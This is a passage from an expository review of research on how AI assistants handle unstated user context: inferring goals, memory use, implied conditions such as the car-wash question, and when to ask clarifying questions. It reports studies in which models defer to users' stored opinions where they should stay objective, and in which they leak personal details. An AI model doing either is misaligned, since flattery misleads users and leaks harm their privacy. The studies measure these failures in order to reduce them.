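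They then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions in three existing benchmarks and scored each agent's report by how well it answered the original question. The average scores on one benchmark, ResearchQA, were as follows.

| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
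| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The columns cover somewhat different questions, since not every question states a preference or a scope. Still, vague terms and missing scope generally lowered scores more than missing preferences did on the other benchmarks too. Removing everything lowered scores by 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

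The citations supported the reports about as well as before, so a reader who checked them would have found nothing wrong. One question asked about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The agent is hard to blame for this, because no reader could have inferred tonsils from the shortened question. Part of each drop comes from uncertainty that any reader would face, so the scores don't measure how badly the agents infer. The last column is also harsher than everyday use, because only 21 percent of the real first attempts lacked more than one kind of information.

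The theory of efficient omission explains missing terminology poorly. Someone who writes "pain relievers" because they have never heard of "non-aspirin NSAIDs" isn't omitting the term to save effort. The junior researchers may have learned some of the terms they added from the agent's first answer.

The agents seldom showed that they had noticed a gap. These are the figures for ResearchQA questions with everything removed.

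| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another benchmark, DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half of its reports. Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more points than those without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, so the large gaps may have lowered the scores, rather than the stated assumptions.

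When the question was incomplete, fewer of the agents' search words came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor anything the agents had read so far. The researchers take these words to come from what the model learned in training, which would mean that it used its prior to fill in what the user left out.

### An instruction as evidence about a goal

Before chatbots were common, robotics researchers had worked out how a machine might treat a command as a clue to what someone wants rather than a complete description of it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the goal, but both receive the same reward for achieving it, which gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

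In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to them and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

If the person ignores the robot, they will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot will then infer that they prefer paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot will infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 to send a clearer message, and the robot's work is worth 3.2 more as a result. A user who adds a few words to help the assistant makes the same kind of trade.

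Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the idea to reward functions that people write down. A designer has certain situations in mind and writes a reward that works well in them. The robot should therefore consider a goal likely if the written reward would have served that goal well in *those* situations:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β · true value of the resulting behavior in the situations the designer had in mind)

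β stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. The formula closely resembles the one for the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model, a comparison the researchers make themselves.

Suppose a designer writes a robot's reward with grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot then comes across lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, but a designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava could have written the same reward as one who didn't care, since neither expected any. The robot should therefore stay uncertain about lava and, if it is cautious, go around it. In simulations, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava.

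This helps with the unforeseen problems from the restaurant example. A user who asks for "a table for four" is probably picturing a restaurant that has one. If the restaurant has only two tables for two, the user's wording is poor evidence about whether those would be acceptable. People can fail to mention something they would care about because it never occurred to them.

### How much to read into the wording

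If people choose their words and actions to inform the listener, it seems a robot should take this into account, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) proposes one that does. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan asked what happens if the robot is wrong about the person.

A literal human (H₀) simply does the task, while a pedagogic human (H₁) acts so as to teach. The literal robot (R₀) assumes a literal human, and the pedagogic robot (R₁) assumes a pedagogic one. If a person walks on the pavement beside a lawn, the literal robot leaves open that they may just have happened to choose the pavement. The pedagogic robot infers with much more confidence that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed if it were.

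Whatever the task, the joint payoffs U come out in this order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three steps. R₁ is by definition the best partner for H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁. H₁ teaches with R₀ in mind, so she does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best partner for H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀. Reading a teacher too literally is therefore never worse than looking for lessons in the behavior of someone who isn't teaching.

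According to the theorem, the pedagogic robot should still do better if the person really is a teacher. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the moves of 60 people in a game on a colored grid, where stepping on some colors lost points. Some players only collected points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot worked out which colors lost points at least as well as the pedagogic robot, even when the players were trying to teach. Only 70 percent of the would-be teachers behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of an ordinary player, and the pedagogic robot's performance dropped more when people didn't behave as its model predicted.

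A "literal" robot here still has a prior and makes inferences, but it doesn't consider what the person could have done to be more informative. In the earlier restaurant example, the user's habits alone made dinner 90 percent likely, and considering that they would probably have mentioned lunch added only 7 percentage points.

The peanut allergy is a more dangerous case. If an assistant overestimates how reliably users mention allergies, it will wrongly treat silence as good evidence that no one has one. People vary a lot and often overestimate what their listener knows, so an assistant should freely use what it knows about restaurants and guests but draw much weaker conclusions from what a user didn't say.

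### Driving to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. The user doesn't say that the car has to be there, because that is obvious from the purpose of the trip.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a right answer doesn't prove understanding either. A model that always recommends driving will get this question right, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 meters to buy a gift card. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit determines whether an unstated condition applies. In the first version of one pair, the user has a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and in the second, a lamp. Ten models answered every version seven times. The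 table shows results for four of the models and for the people who checked the questions.

| | Respected the condition when it applied | Acted on it when it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

All ten models inferred a condition that wasn't implied more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on a test with only questions where no condition was implied, but it ranked fourth when questions with an implied condition also counted. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which most people agreed.

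Models still had trouble when something had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They respected that condition 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for other kinds of conditions. When the user wanted new tires from a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving only 46 percent of the time.

Tests on seven openly available models suggest why. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For a trip to a coffee shop, the models reasonably leaned more toward driving as the distance grew. They did the same for the car wash, where distance shouldn't matter. Needing the car increased their preference for driving only somewhat at every distance. Six of the seven recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at a distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, depending on the model.

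Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason assistants miss what was not said. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distracting numbers around the flaw. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. The researchers had selected questions that models got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. But when asked about the same facts without the task, the models often knew the answer. Reporting bias can't explain those failures, because the models had learned the fact and didn't apply it.

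Advice to think harder helped little. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, including one that told the model to first list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations made a model reliably better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was small. The prompt to list conditions made GPT-5.4 assume conditions that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a short prompt that guided its reasoning. When the same guidance was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products, it produced 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. This result covers only one question and one model, but it fits the finding that models overlook requirements in a long list.

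Which error matters more depends partly on how common such unstated conditions are. If one applied in 100 of 1,000 requests, then at the rates in the table GPT-5.4 would miss it in 8 of those 100 and act on an absent condition in 279 of the other 900. Real requests are easier than these pairs, so both numbers should be much lower. But the rarer such conditions are, the larger the share of an assistant's errors that will come from assuming a condition that doesn't apply.

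Missing a condition usually does more harm in each case than assuming one that doesn't apply. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the tire shop has to go home for the car. With a peanut allergy, the difference is far greater. Some bias toward caution is therefore reasonable, but it should depend on the stakes rather than be a general habit of assuming conditions.

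The way people grade models may encourage them to read too much into a request. Li and colleagues had a language model grade answers to pairs of questions, telling it which condition each pair was about. In the versions where the condition didn't apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A developer who trained an assistant on such grades would be teaching it to make that mistake.

### When most users want something else

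An assistant can have a perfectly accurate prior and still serve some people badly every time. Suppose 80 percent of users want dinner at half past seven and 20 percent want it at six, and nobody mentions the time. The assistant's best policy is to book half past seven for everyone, which is right 80 percent of the time but wrong for the early diners at every booking. If it instead booked six o'clock for a random fifth of users, it would be right for an early diner one time in five, but its overall accuracy would fall to 68 percent.

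The early diners could add "at six", and an efficient speaker would do so if they knew what the assistant would assume. But someone whose whole family eats at six may not realize that the time needs stating. Users outside the United States had a similar problem when Llama interpreted "we" as Americans, because they had no reason to think their question was unusual.

People who want something unusual also need to be more explicit. Suppose 1 percent of users want to eat at five and 20 percent at half past six. Everyone in the first group asks for "an early table", and so does half of the second. Among users who say this, those who want half past six still outnumber those who want five by ten to one, so the assistant should book half past six. The phrase does hint at five o'clock, but too weakly to outweigh how few users want that time.

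Two of the shortened research questions illustrate the difference. One originally asked how sodium hydroxide improves a zeolite, a mineral that absorbs gases. When the question mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, presumably because they are common choices, and its score rose. The other originally asked about the worm-trapping nets of one fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When the question mentioned only "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote about other species, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

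To serve the early diner, the assistant needs a fact about this user. Better general knowledge won't help, because the assistant already has the exact share of people who eat at six. If people book their usual time nine times out of ten, a single past booking at six raises the probability that this user is an early diner from 20 percent to 69 percent.

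## Finding the missing context without asking

The early diner's calendar, mail or past chats may already show when they like to eat. An assistant with access to these can check them before it guesses or asks. Checking adds to C′, the part of the context that the assistant has. Checking can't reveal a preference the user hasn't formed, and any of these sources can be misleading.

### The conversation so far

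The nearest source of missing context is the current conversation, which a language model normally rereads before each reply. The conversation supplies details the user left out because earlier messages made them obvious, such as which restaurant "the second one" is. The user wrote or received all of these messages, so most of the conversation is common ground.

Earlier conversation can mislead a model when the user has moved on to something else. Someone who has spent an hour planning a cheap family dinner and then asks where to take a client probably doesn't want another cheap place. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which leftover text from a previous task made models' answers worse.

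A long conversation also lets two people develop shorthand, as the tangram players did with "the ice skater". Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether GPT-5 does the same. Partners took turns describing ten tangram figures to each other, and each figure came up five times. Pairs of people went from 81 to 93 percent correct while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 went from 56 to 99 percent, but their descriptions only shortened from 58 words to 56. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 went from 54 percent to only about 70, and still used about 30 words per description at the end.

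GPT-5 can therefore settle on stable descriptions, but it did so far better with a copy of itself than with a person. People mostly said what a figure looked like, while GPT-5 mostly listed the shapes in it. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and shorten them over time, messages between people and GPT-5 became as short as those between two people. These mixed pairs also became slightly more accurate, but they stayed well below human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures similarly before they can build on each other's descriptions.

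Training helps models develop shorthand with a listener. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to be both understood and brief. Over the course of games about photographs, their messages to human listeners became 41 percent shorter and succeeded 16 percent more often. But the model wrote the messages in those games, whereas an assistant has to learn the *user's* shorthand. That may be easier than the tangram results suggest, because understanding "the usual place" requires a record of where the user goes rather than the ability to see what a shape resembles.

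### Files and code

Files can supply names, formats and earlier decisions that a user doesn't repeat. The most detailed evidence comes from a Google study by Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* is the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study concerns Transform Code, a tool in Google's internal programming environment. A developer selects some code, types a short request such as "simplify this", and accepts or rejects the proposed edit.

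Nam and colleagues analyzed a month of usage logs from early 2025. After rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing the code themselves (33.5 percent), but 24.3 percent of the time they sent the tool another request. About 7 percent of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous one word for word, and in rare cases developers sent the same request up to 13 times. Those who did reword a request usually changed little. The researchers suspect that developers weigh the effort of prompting against what they expect to gain. This explanation fits the idea of an efficient speaker, except that repeating a request gives the tool almost no new information.

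To find out what the failed requests lacked, the researchers compared the rejected edits with the developers' code half an hour later, or with corrections developers had submitted. They classified 72 requests, giving some two labels.

| What was missing | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector", without the type of vector |
| How to carry out the change | 28 | "replace with read -r -p", without how to assign the input |
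| What the developer was trying to achieve | 12 | "make it simpler" |
| Background about the rest of the code | 11 | A request to add a library, without its path |
| Where to make the change, or how widely | 6 | "surround values with #", without which values |

The developers seem to have left the background out of 11 requests by mistake, apparently assuming that the tool had access to the whole codebase. It had no access to the relevant parts.

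Nam and colleagues then built AutoPrompter, which uses a language model to write fuller versions of a request from the original words, the surrounding code and the rejected edit. It fixed 9 of 33 failed requests (27 percent). When the researchers also showed it the edit the developer wanted, it fixed about 37 percent, which they treat as the most that rewording could fix. The other failures had different causes, such as the limits of the model making the edits. By that estimate, AutoPrompter fixed about three-quarters of the requests that better wording could fix, although the sample is very small.

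AutoPrompter got its best results by choosing the version whose edit differed most from the rejected one, but an assistant has no rejected edit to compare against on a first attempt. When AutoPrompter instead picked the version it rated most promising, it fixed about 17 percent of the failures. The test included only requests that had failed, so it doesn't measure how often the same rewriting would spoil a request that had worked.

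Developers can also write the context down once. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a guidance file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents follow these files and test and explore more thoroughly as a result, but don't perform significantly better. Perhaps the files mostly contain what a capable agent would have found or done anyway, which an efficient writer would leave out.

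An AI can have access to a document without knowing that the user relies on it. If a user writes "Invite everyone on the guest list" and the folder contains five guest lists, reading all five may not reveal which one they mean. Knowing which list they had open this morning would help more. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that collects such clues from screenshots and other records of computer use. It writes statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it can infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is preparing to attend a wedding. The drawback is that the system monitors nearly everything the user does on the computer.

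The opposite mistake is to assume that the user knows everything the assistant has found. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports that some models that handle images overestimate common ground when the two sides see different things. An assistant that has read all five lists might write "I used the updated one" to a user who doesn't know there was an update.

### Records of earlier sessions

Records of earlier sessions can supply habits and lasting facts, such as a usual dinner time or a friend's allergy. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records help with 400 requests such as "book that flight", in which the missing details appeared only in past conversations. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls for both missing and wrong details. The model scored 10.0 without any records, 30.7 with records found by the best search method, and 53.8 when given exactly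 the right records.

Finding the right record was therefore the largest difficulty, but the models (from the older Qwen2.5 family) also used the records poorly. They made the most errors on details that the user had never mentioned and that should have stayed at the tool's default setting. They often invented a plausible value instead, sometimes based on something irrelevant in the history.

Sometimes the assistant has to generalize because the answer isn't in the records. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, give the example of a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and who now wants a flight. The assistant should infer economy class, although no earlier session involved flying. Yoon and colleagues restrict such inferences to *how* to do something, such as the price range.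 Details of *what* to do, such as the date or destination, change with every request, so they are hard to predict from habits.

They tested five models on requests that gave no clue to the preference. The missing value had appeared in the user's history several times, once, or never. These are the average scores, again out of 100.

| What the model received | Several times | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
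| The whole history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Passages found by a search | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| Organized notes (A-MEM) | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| A checked summary of preferences (PREFINE) | 78 | 72 | 32 |

Searching the user's history did worse than supplying all of it, probably because a short request contains few words to search with. PREFINE, the paper's own method, has a model propose a preference after each session, then checks it against everything the user has done so far. The check mattered most. In a comparison on three of the models, the score was 58 with it and 22 without it.

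However, nobody knows what the user would have chosen for values that never appeared. Yoon and colleagues assembled most of their "users" from separate dialogues and counted an answer as right if it matched the overall preference. Real people are less consistent, and someone who eats cheaply may still pay for a comfortable seat on a long flight.

### Memories that intrude or expire

Many assistants paste their whole list of memories into every new conversation, whether or not the user has them in mind. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on questions where some of these memories were irrelevant. For the median model, the irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53 percent of cases. In other questions, the list included the user's opinions, and the median model deferred to them in 97 percent of cases where it should have been objective. The researchers had searched for combinations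 of memories and questions that would cause these errors, so the rates are far higher than in everyday use.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) gives a better idea of what memory adds because it includes results for agents without memory. Undue agreement with the user rose from 19.3 percent without memory to about 37–45 percent with it.

Sorting memories by subject reduces the problem but creates new errors. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), a model filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health. Another answer, to a question about church charity, applied the user's ruthless approach to evicting tenants.

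Records also go out of date. *STALE* (2026) found that a model may recognize that a memory is no longer valid and still fail to act on the new information. For example, if a user who has moved asks for "somewhere near my flat", an assistant might mention the move but still search near the old address. Models were especially easy to mislead when the request was worded as if the old fact were still true.

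Better records are part of the remedy. A reader in another session doesn't have the original conversation, so a note has to be longer than the remark it records. The rules for writing memories in *DyadMem* (2026) follow this logic by requiring the writer to explain an unclear "she" or "that store" in parentheses, as in "she (the user's older sister)", and forbidding the writer to change "plans to do" to "has done".

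Even when a memory is accurate and relevant, using it may violate someone's privacy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) applies a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity* to assistants with memory. Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first disclosed it. Telling the restaurant about a guest's peanut allergy respects those norms, but mentioning it in the invitation to the other guests might not. The risk grows as an assistant handles more tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model and found that after 48 tasks it had leaked about 26 percent of personal details at least once. Training the model to judge what each context allows kept the figure below 5 percent.

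### What the surroundings reveal

Some conditions are in no record because nobody thought to state them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argued that a robot can infer many of these from its surroundings, because people have already arranged the places they live in to suit their preferences. People forget to mention such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them.

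In the main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The robot considers what Alice might care about, and for each possibility adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(past | preferences), over every past that ends in the present state

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, one of two equally short routes goes through the vase, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would have taken that route half the time, and the vase would have had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. A robot that started out undecided should now be 97 percent sure that she cares (32 ÷ 33). But if the vase stands in a corner where Alice never walks, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

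Shah and colleagues found both results in simulation. Their robot, which inferred Alice's preferences, avoided the vase in her path but broke one far from it. Robots that avoided changing things spared both vases, but they wouldn't make changes Alice wanted. Shah's robot saw apples in a basket and began picking more without any instruction. It also gave a toy train a new battery after seeing that one battery was gone and the train was still running.

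The researchers had told the robot exactly how its world worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed some of this help by having neural networks learn the features and work backwards from the present. The method did fairly well on simulated robots, in some cases from a single snapshot, but the paper concluded that the surroundings can't fully replace other information about the goal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treated the state of the world as one of many kinds of evidence about what people want, alongside rewards and corrections.

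An assistant can also look for evidence of a user's preferences on their computer. If every file name in a folder starts with a date, the assistant should probably name a new file the same way. A calendar with no meetings before ten suggests that the user dislikes early ones, but perhaps nobody has ever proposed one, in which case the empty mornings aren't evidence of a preference.

### Agents that don't look

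An assistant can also find out what a request requires by checking the state of the device. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to discover that the phone is set to play different sound in each ear and to play louder in the right ear, and then change both settings.

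The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, so everyday performance should be better. In the partial failures, agents often acted without first checking settings or calendars they could have read. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise found that too little exploration limited agents more than poor recall did. It attributes this to developers optimizing agents to finish a task in few steps.

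Newer agents with web search have a similar weakness. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) describes a user who asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan a trip around Normandy. The model recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When the user asked about the museum directly, the model easily found the closure.

In the main test, the researchers asked agents for recommendations when an obvious candidate had recently died. For example, a user wants a veteran British computer scientist to write a foreword, but Tony Hoare, an obvious choice, died in March 2026. At high reasoning effort, agents nearly always gave the right answer when asked whether the person was alive. When the request didn't raise the question, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. These requests were unusually hard because the researchers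 kept only those for which a model without search named the dead person every time.

In most setups, over three-quarters of these failures occurred because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive. GPT-5.4 ran a search for 41.5 percent of the requests at low effort and 97.5 percent at high effort, where it did better than any other model.

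## When to ask and when to proceed on an assumption

An assistant may search every source it has and still not know which of two things the user wants. It can then ask, or pick the likelier one and carry on. The value of information is a way to compare these options. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for a question a as

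V(a | h) = E[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, o is the user's answer, y is a result the assistant could deliver, and U(y) is its value to the user. The last term is the highest value the assistant can expect to deliver with what it knows now. The term before it is the highest value it can expect to deliver after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. Asking a question makes sense if the difference is greater than the burden it places on the user.

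Suppose a user says "Book a table for four on Friday," and there is an 80 percent chance that "Friday" means this week and a 20 percent chance that it means next week. The right booking is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If the assistant guesses this week, the expected value is 8. If it asks, it will book the right day, and the value is 10 minus 1, or 9. The assistant should ask, because the answer raises the booking's expected value by 2 and the question subtracts only 1.

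If the user can correct a wrong booking and this reduces its value by only 2, a wrong guess is still worth 8. Guessing is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, more than the 9 from asking. If a wrong guess instead loses 50, perhaps because the restaurant keeps a large deposit, guessing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. That is worse than doing nothing, while asking is still worth 9.

The assistant's uncertainty is 0.72 bits in all three cases, but the damage from a mistake differs. If q is the chance that the guess is wrong, D is how much worse the wrong result is than the right one, and c is the harm done by asking, the assistant should ask when q × D is greater than c. If c is 1, it should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent in the first case, 50 percent in the second and 1.7 percent in the third. If serving peanuts to an allergic guest does 10,000 times as much harm as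 asking, the assistant should ask even when the chance of that mistake is one in 5,000.

The formula values a question as if the assistant will act as soon as it has the answer, so it can undervalue a question that mainly helps to choose the next one. For example, an assistant that learns the guests are colleagues may still not know which restaurant to choose, but it now has a reason to ask about a private room.

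### Training an assistant to ask

Nobody gives an assistant these probabilities and values, so it has to predict which questions are worth asking. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do this for image requests. They started with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. Another model split each description into details, such as a red car or a cat on the left, and rated their importance. The researchers hid 1 to 15 details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

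The assistant then questioned a simulated user, a model that had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. Afterwards the assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and another model checked what share of the hidden details it contained. Training rewarded the assistant according to that share. The assistant had 32 conversations about each request, and training reinforced what it did in the conversations that recovered more details than the average.

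These are the shares of hidden details that it recovered on 78 descriptions it hadn't seen in training.

| | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training did not make the assistant's guesses any better, so the improvement came from the conversation. The untrained model asked just as many questions but learned little from the answers.

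Some of the gain came from longer questions, which were 22 to 37 words longer after training. A long question can cover several details, so comparing assistants by the number of questions they ask overstates the benefit of training. When the assistants decided how much to ask, training raised recovery of the hidden details by 45 to 58 percentage points. That gain fell to 6 to 17 points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions. The adjustment is probably too strict, because a description that includes more of the hidden details is bound to be longer.

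The trained assistants also stopped asking questions too early. When they could choose how many to ask, they asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one per detail.

The researchers made important details more likely to be deleted, which is nearly the opposite of what an efficient speaker does. Someone who wants a picture of a red car on a beach will mention the car and the beach but leave out the color of the sky. If a test deletes the car, the assistant has an obvious and very useful question to ask. The 78.2 percent is therefore probably higher than the share of a real user's omissions that an assistant could recover by asking, and the 14.8 percent is probably lower than the share it could guess. This problem is worse than the usual one with tests that delete details, because random deletion would at least leave most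 of the important ones in place. Details that users leave out by mistake are again an exception.

The second part of the study avoided this problem because people wrote their own requests. Each of 76 participants saw a photograph, asked for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the untrained assistant and three times with the trained one, without seeing any generated image until the end. The researchers measured how much closer the conversation brought the final description and image to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

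| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got about twice the improvement, though they read and wrote more. Both improvements are small in absolute terms. The participants' first requests were typically 74 words long, so they left out much less than the simulated requests did. But the participants still omitted details that a good question elicited, even though they could see the photograph throughout.

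The participants were paid, expected a bonus for good results, and knew exactly what the picture should look like. Someone undecided about the terrace has no photograph to consult and may be less patient.

### Questions in the middle of a long task

A question is more disruptive when an agent has to stop work until the user replies. Pu and colleagues built their test by deleting details from long tasks, and agents could ask a simulated user who knew what was missing. One group of 100 tasks required agents to use various outside tools and services. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and how often it asked any questions.

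| Model | Complete task | Details deleted, no questions | Details deleted, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The researchers chose the tasks so that half were impossible without the deleted details, and the size of the drop reflects that choice. The recovery is more informative. Asking questions restored more than half of the loss for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, but no model regained its original score. Results on other kinds of tasks were mixed. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of attempts and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and gained nothing. On simulated office work, no model gained more than about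 7 points.

In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When told that the user was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7 points. The questions to the busy executive added about 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions to the available user added about 0.06 each. The model could apparently distinguish, at least partly, between more and less useful questions, and it dropped the less useful ones when told that the user was busy.

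Vague wording sometimes caused more trouble than leaving the detail out entirely. When "the file" replaced a file name, agents often chose a file confidently, whereas deleting the mention made it easier for them to notice that something was missing.

### How many questions are enough

Noticing that information is missing is easier than judging how much is missing. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the answer is an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. If the answer is the shark, the model only has to ask whether it has gills. If it is the turtle, the model also has to ask whether it lays eggs, which rules out the dolphin, and whether it has feathers, which rules out the penguin.

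Their August 2026 test contains 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, models rarely said that nothing was missing (0.6 percent of the time). But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right facts in more than 40 percent of problems with two missing facts, or 20 percent of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

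Models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, such conversations ended with enough information nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) as those that began with a good question. In the medical problems, the order of the questions also mattered, because whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked all the necessary questions but in the wrong order gave the right answer less often.

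These problems have one correct answer and the test doesn't penalize questions, so stopping early is always a mistake. A user looking for a restaurant may prefer the assistant to stop after one question and accept a small risk. But the models in this test stopped because they failed to detect that they were missing information, not to save anyone time. An assistant that makes this error will also stop early when the stakes are high.

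### Better prompts don't supply the answer

Developers might hope to avoid questions by improving the prompt, for example with a *prompt optimizer*, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, July 2026) applied two prompt optimizers to tasks with missing information.

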